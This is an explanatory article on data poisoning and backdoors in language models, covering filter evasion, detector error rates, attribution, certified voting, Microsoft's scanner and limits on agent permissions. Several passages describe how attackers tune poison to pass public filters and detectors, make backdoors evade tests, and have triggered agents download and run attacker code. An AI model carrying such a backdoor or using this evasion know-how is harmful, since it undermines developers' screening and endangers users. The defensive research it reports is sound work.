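The filters developers already run to improve their data mostly judge a document's form, so they can't be relied on to catch poison. Zhang and colleagues found errors in about two thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples, yet nearly all of its code passed a public filter. Of the pages they tested from crawler tarpits, 16.4% survived filtering at first, but 91.9% did after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. The likely reason is a common rule, introduced with the C4 corpus, that discards lines without closing punctuation.

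The results for comments were similar. When Graf and colleagues replaced real comments with poisoned ones, 5.5% of the pages passed Dolma 3's filters, compared with 7.2% with the original comments. They did not consider the difference significant. Even if the difference is real, the filters removed only about a quarter of the poisoned pages that would have passed with their original comments.

Deduplication adds little protection, since it removes copies of a text but not reworded versions.

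### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose that a developer has a detector designed specifically for poison. The corpus has 300 million documents, roughly enough for a model with 13 billion parameters, and 250 of them are poisoned. The detector catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents:

poisoned documents left: 250 × 0.01 = 2.5

clean documents discarded: 299,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 300,000

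Only about one in 1,200 flagged documents is poisoned. Reading every flagged document at one a minute would take 5,000 hours, so the developer would delete them all. This loss is acceptable in pretraining because it is only 0.1% of the corpus, and developers routinely discard far more than that for poor quality. The two or three poisoned documents that remain are well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor at any model size in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

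The loss may not be even, however. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a poison filter for multimodal training data, warns that unequal removal rates can change the make-up of the remaining data. If one language supplies 1% of the corpus, or 3 million documents, and all the false alarms fall on it, it loses a tenth of its documents. A developer should therefore count the removals by language and source before deleting anything. *TraceGuard* also cautions against treating a removal as proof that the contributor meant harm, and with 1,200 false alarms for each poisoned document, nearly everyone whose page the detector flags is innocent.

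The same error rates would be tolerable for fine-tuning data, since 0.1% of the example company's 40,000 vendor examples is only 40. But real detectors often do much worse. One guard model that Boisvert and colleagues tried on customer-service data flagged half of the clean examples. The company will not want to throw away 20,000 examples it has paid for.

The 99% detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Researchers usually measure detection rates on poison that was not written to evade the detector being tested. An attacker with a copy of the detector can draft 25,000 documents with a text generator, test them privately, and post only the 250 or so that pass. The detector then catches none of the poison that reaches the corpus, even though it caught 99% of the drafts. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can do this with any filter that its developer has released.

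Keeping the detector secret makes the attack harder. An attacker who can't test documents against it before posting needs 25,000 poisoned documents in the unscreened corpus for 250 to pass screening. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, that means trying about 19 million pages instead of 190,000. But a detector can leak, and a public one trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, so the developer should not rely on secrecy.

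### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns what most examples look like and scores each one by how much it differs from them. This can expose a strange string of symbols, or a system command among cookery questions. It works badly if the attacker's examples match the rest in subject and style.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three anomaly detectors on a dataset of maths questions and answers, as a stand-in for data that a developer collects from the public. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. Each poisoned example looked like an ordinary exchange about maths, but the poison made the finished model more likely to reveal questions that other people had contributed, which is not a backdoor in the usual sense. They ran the detectors on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together, and set them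 to flag 2% of the examples.

Five of these nine configurations found no poisoned examples. The best, a detector called CVDD applied to the responses, found 38.8% of them, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. That would leave about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples in the data. In a separate run, 50 poisoned examples were enough to let an outsider extract 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. The researchers also asked a language model to judge each example for quality, safety and privacy, and it found 4.1% of the poisoned examples.

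In one configuration, a detector called DATE found 40% of the poisoned instructions, but only 2% of its alarms were correct. The researchers removed duplicate texts before scoring, and the two rates together imply that the 100 poisoned examples contained only about five different instructions, of which DATE found two. Simply counting repeated instructions might therefore have exposed the attack, since five instructions that each appear about 20 times should stand out unless the clean questions are just as repetitive. An attacker could avoid this by varying the wording, but the count takes seconds and is worth running first.

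### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

If a customer reports that a company's coding assistant keeps inserting a certain web address, an engineer can search the training data for that address. This is the simplest form of training-data attribution, which means identifying the examples that caused an output.

A text search fails if the behaviour has no fixed wording. The engineer can then convert the training examples and the bad output to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and look for the examples closest to the output. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this method on 6,120 outputs from 12 models that they had backdoored. The training examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger.

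A close match shows resemblance but does not prove cause. Influence functions try to estimate cause directly, by calculating how the weights would change if one example had been missing:

change in weights ≈ (1 ÷ n) × H⁻¹ × g

Here n is the number of training examples, and g is the gradient of the missing example's loss, which shows how that loss changes as the weights change. H measures how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights.

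A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose training fits the weight to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss for each number is half its squared distance from the weight. The best weight is their average, 5. For the number 9, the gradient is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1. The estimated effect of removing the 9 is −4 ÷ 3 ≈ −1.3, which gives a weight of about 3.7. Retraining on 2 and 4 alone gives 3. The estimate has the right direction but is too small, because the formula treats the removal as a tiny change. With a million examples, this error would be negligible.

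Language models cause two further problems. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and engineers have to use rough approximations. The loss also has a far more complicated shape than in the example. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues note in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) that guarantees based on influence functions can be inaccurate for such models.

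Poisoned documents also come in groups. If 250 documents plant the same backdoor, removing any one of them leaves the backdoor working, so each document's estimated influence can be small even though the group is entirely responsible. An engineer should look for clusters of similar documents near the top of the ranking, then train a small model without them and see whether the behaviour disappears.

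Attribution is therefore mostly useful for cleaning up after an incident. It needs a bad output to start from, but once somebody has found one piece of a dishonest writer's poison, it can find the rest.

### Voting among separately trained models

Certified defences allow for some poison getting through, and come with a proof that a limited amount cannot change a given answer. One of the best known is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020. The developer divides the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each, and decides each answer by a vote across the models.

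Each poisoned example is in only one part. It can therefore affect only one model and change at most one vote. Suppose that the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. The most damaging change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. With m poisoned examples, the lead is still at least:

(a − m) − (b + m) = a − b − 2m

If each poisoned example can affect at most one model's vote, m poisoned examples cannot change the winner as long as m is less than (a − b) ÷ 2, where a is the number of votes for the winner and b is the number for the runner-up. If 1,000 models vote on whether a program is safe, with 750 voting no and 250 voting yes, the lead is 500, so 249 or fewer poisoned examples could not have changed the result, whatever they contained.

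This proof depends on how the developer divides the data. If documents were assigned to the models in turn, one extra document at the start would push every later document to a different model, and all the votes could change. Assigning each document by a hash of its contents avoids this. Editing a document can still change two votes, because the edited version may go to a different model.

The method works for small image classifiers, but even there it takes a lot of computation. Sosnin and colleagues cite a version for a dataset of handwritten digits that used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours. The method is much less practical for a language model. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, even a unanimous vote needs at least 501 models. Splitting 260 billion tokens evenly among them would give each about 519 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with only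 26 million parameters, which is far too small for a useful assistant, and all 501 models would have to run for every answer.

Voting is also difficult when answers are open-ended. If 501 models each write a function, they will probably produce hundreds of different functions, none with a majority. The models could vote on one token at a time instead, but a 500-token answer would then need a safe lead in all 500 votes. The lead could be close to zero wherever several words would do equally well.

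Voting is more realistic for small classifiers inside the pipeline, such as a quality filter, because their output is a single label. If a developer trained 21 filters on separate sets of labelled pages, ten poisoned pages in those sets could not overturn a unanimous vote. This would protect the filter from poison in its own training data but would not make it better at recognising poison in the corpus.

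### Bounding every possible change to the weights

Sosnin and colleagues' method, Abstract Gradient Training, needs only one model. During training, it keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight, far enough apart to include any value the attacker could have caused.

If one example in a batch of ten may be poisoned, and the training code limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, replacing that example can move the batch's average gradient by at most 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight can differ from its clean value by at most 0.02 after the first step. The program widens its limits on the weight by that amount before the next step. After training, it checks whether every model within the limits would give the same answer to a test question. If so, no poisoning allowed under these assumptions could have changed that answer.

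The limits widen as training continues because each new gradient depends on weights that are already uncertain. The program also assumes the worst case for every weight separately, although one set of poisoned examples usually could not cause all these worst cases at once. The limits can therefore become too wide to prove anything. Sosnin and colleagues found that adding neurons or layers generally weakened the guarantee and that larger batches strengthened it.

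Its main advantage is speed. On the handwritten digits, the calculation took seconds rather than 20 hours, but voting gave stronger guarantees in every test. For retinal scans, the team fine-tuned only the last layer of a small network. About 600 wrong labels in each batch of 6,000 were enough to lower the guaranteed accuracy to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning.

A slower version treats the whole training run as one optimisation problem. For a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, it reduced the total width of the limits from 340 to 15, but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds. It cannot yet exactly represent cross-entropy, the loss that language models are normally trained to reduce. The fast version can handle cross-entropy but gives loose limits when there are many possible answers, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.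 Neither version is close to certifying a model with billions of weights.

### Why benchmark scores do not reveal a backdoor

Without a guarantee, a developer has to test the finished model. Normal benchmarks do not help, because their questions do not contain the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with a model that answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and ignores wrong suggestions from the user. Poisoned examples teach it to accept those suggestions whenever the prompt starts with a certain phrase. It then follows the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase is present, while its accuracy on prompts without the phrase stays at about 88%.

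A benchmark measures only the 88%. Adding more questions makes that figure more precise but does not test the backdoor unless a question includes the trigger phrase. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Testing a model on every possible trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², strings of five tokens. A practical test has to narrow the search first.

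### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, published a scanner that does this with the model's help. It relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise its poisoned examples. The defender needs the model's files but does not have to know the trigger or the payload. The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often produces whole training examples, including the trigger.
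2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signals, described below.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts. It flags the model if one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

The first signal is the pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. The second is a fall in the entropy, or randomness, of the model's output. A request for a poem normally has many possible continuations, but a trigger with a fixed payload leaves only one. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate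 trigger is added to the prompt.

These signals appear only when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the average disorder of attention in clean and backdoored models on clean inputs and found no consistent difference. The scanner therefore depends heavily on the first step, because without a candidate close to the trigger it has no signal to measure.

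The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Payload | Model | Tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed hostile sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| A fixed hostile sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| A fixed hostile sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| A fixed hostile sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
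| A fixed hostile sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| A fixed hostile sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced the fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It usually recovered the complete trigger, but a fragment could also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

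The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, all 13 would still pass about 5% of the time. One clean Llama model also came close to the threshold, because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. A site that hosts a hundred thousand models would need a much better estimate, since even a 1% rate would mean about a thousand false alarms.

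The scanner missed five models with the fixed sentence. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, and in the insecure-code model it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

The bigger doubt is about how the team made the backdoors, because half of the examples in each fine-tuning dataset were poisoned. For the fixed sentence, about 1,300 poisoned examples had the same trigger and response, so the models were likely to memorise them. An attacker who slips 250 varied documents into a pretraining corpus gives the model far less repeated text to memorise, and the team did not test that case. The 88% therefore applies best to downloaded models that someone has backdoored by fine-tuning, which are still a realistic threat to the example company.

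Microsoft also says that the scanner cannot check a model available only as an online service, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model. The team expects that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial guesses useless. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences.

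### Triggers that are ideas rather than strings

A trigger does not have to be a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, however the user phrased it. In one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak evidence of the memorisation that Microsoft's scanner relies on. This may be because of the kind of trigger, or because only about 5% of their training data contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests.

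Their alternative compares the suspect model with a second model. They train a public model, which they believe is clean, to copy the suspect's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts rarely involve the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the topics by how much the activations differ.

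For the Voldemort backdoor, the subject "harry potter" ranked first of 518, although the prompts about it did not contain the trigger. A person reading the top of the list would know to investigate that subject. When the team trained the backdoored model to evade this test, the backdoor became less reliable. In the most evasive version, "harry potter" dropped to 86th, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers.

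The ranking worked better than chance for all eight backdoored models they tested, each with about 7 billion parameters. However, the team had deliberately included a few subjects close to the triggers, so a defender with a general list of prompts might do worse. The method also gives little help in finding a trigger that is a meaningless string, because such a string has no related subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove a model has no backdoor. For the example company, this test and Microsoft's scanner would complement each other.

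Knowing the payload makes the problem easier but does not solve it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to a trigger based on meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This would help, but a defender would still have to test any trigger the model produced.

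### Limiting what a deployed agent can do

If screening and testing both miss a backdoor, the damage depends on what the model can do. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends controlling the agent's actions, because a backdoored agent has to issue a harmful command whatever the trigger. These controls include sandboxes, minimal permissions, lists of allowed operations, human confirmation for risky operations, and classifiers that check each command before it runs.

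In that experiment, the payload downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. An agent in a sandbox that can reach only two approved sites could still write the command, but the download would fail. This would work even if the operator didn't know the trigger, the server's address or that the model had a backdoor.

A fixed limit of this kind is stronger than a classifier that makes a new decision each time. Suppose that a triggered agent issues the malicious command in half of its attempts, and that a classifier misses 1% of those commands. Each triggered request then has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 triggered requests is:

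1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Human confirmation, like two-person approval, can become a formality, so the agent should ask for it only before rare and serious actions, such as publishing a package or changing a password.

Sensible defaults for the example company would be to limit the assistant's edits to the current project, run tests without internet access, and keep release credentials out of the assistant's reach. Each restriction makes the assistant less convenient. For instance, some tests need the internet, so developers will want to turn that restriction off. The company could offer a list of allowed services for each project, so that a customer who needs one outside service does not have to allow full internet access.

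Permissions protect much less against a payload that looks like the agent's normal work. A coding assistant must be able to write code, so no permission can stop it from adding a subtle vulnerability to a file it was asked to edit. The vulnerability takes effect when the customer runs the program outside the sandbox. The customer therefore still needs vulnerability scans and a person to review changes to security-critical code.
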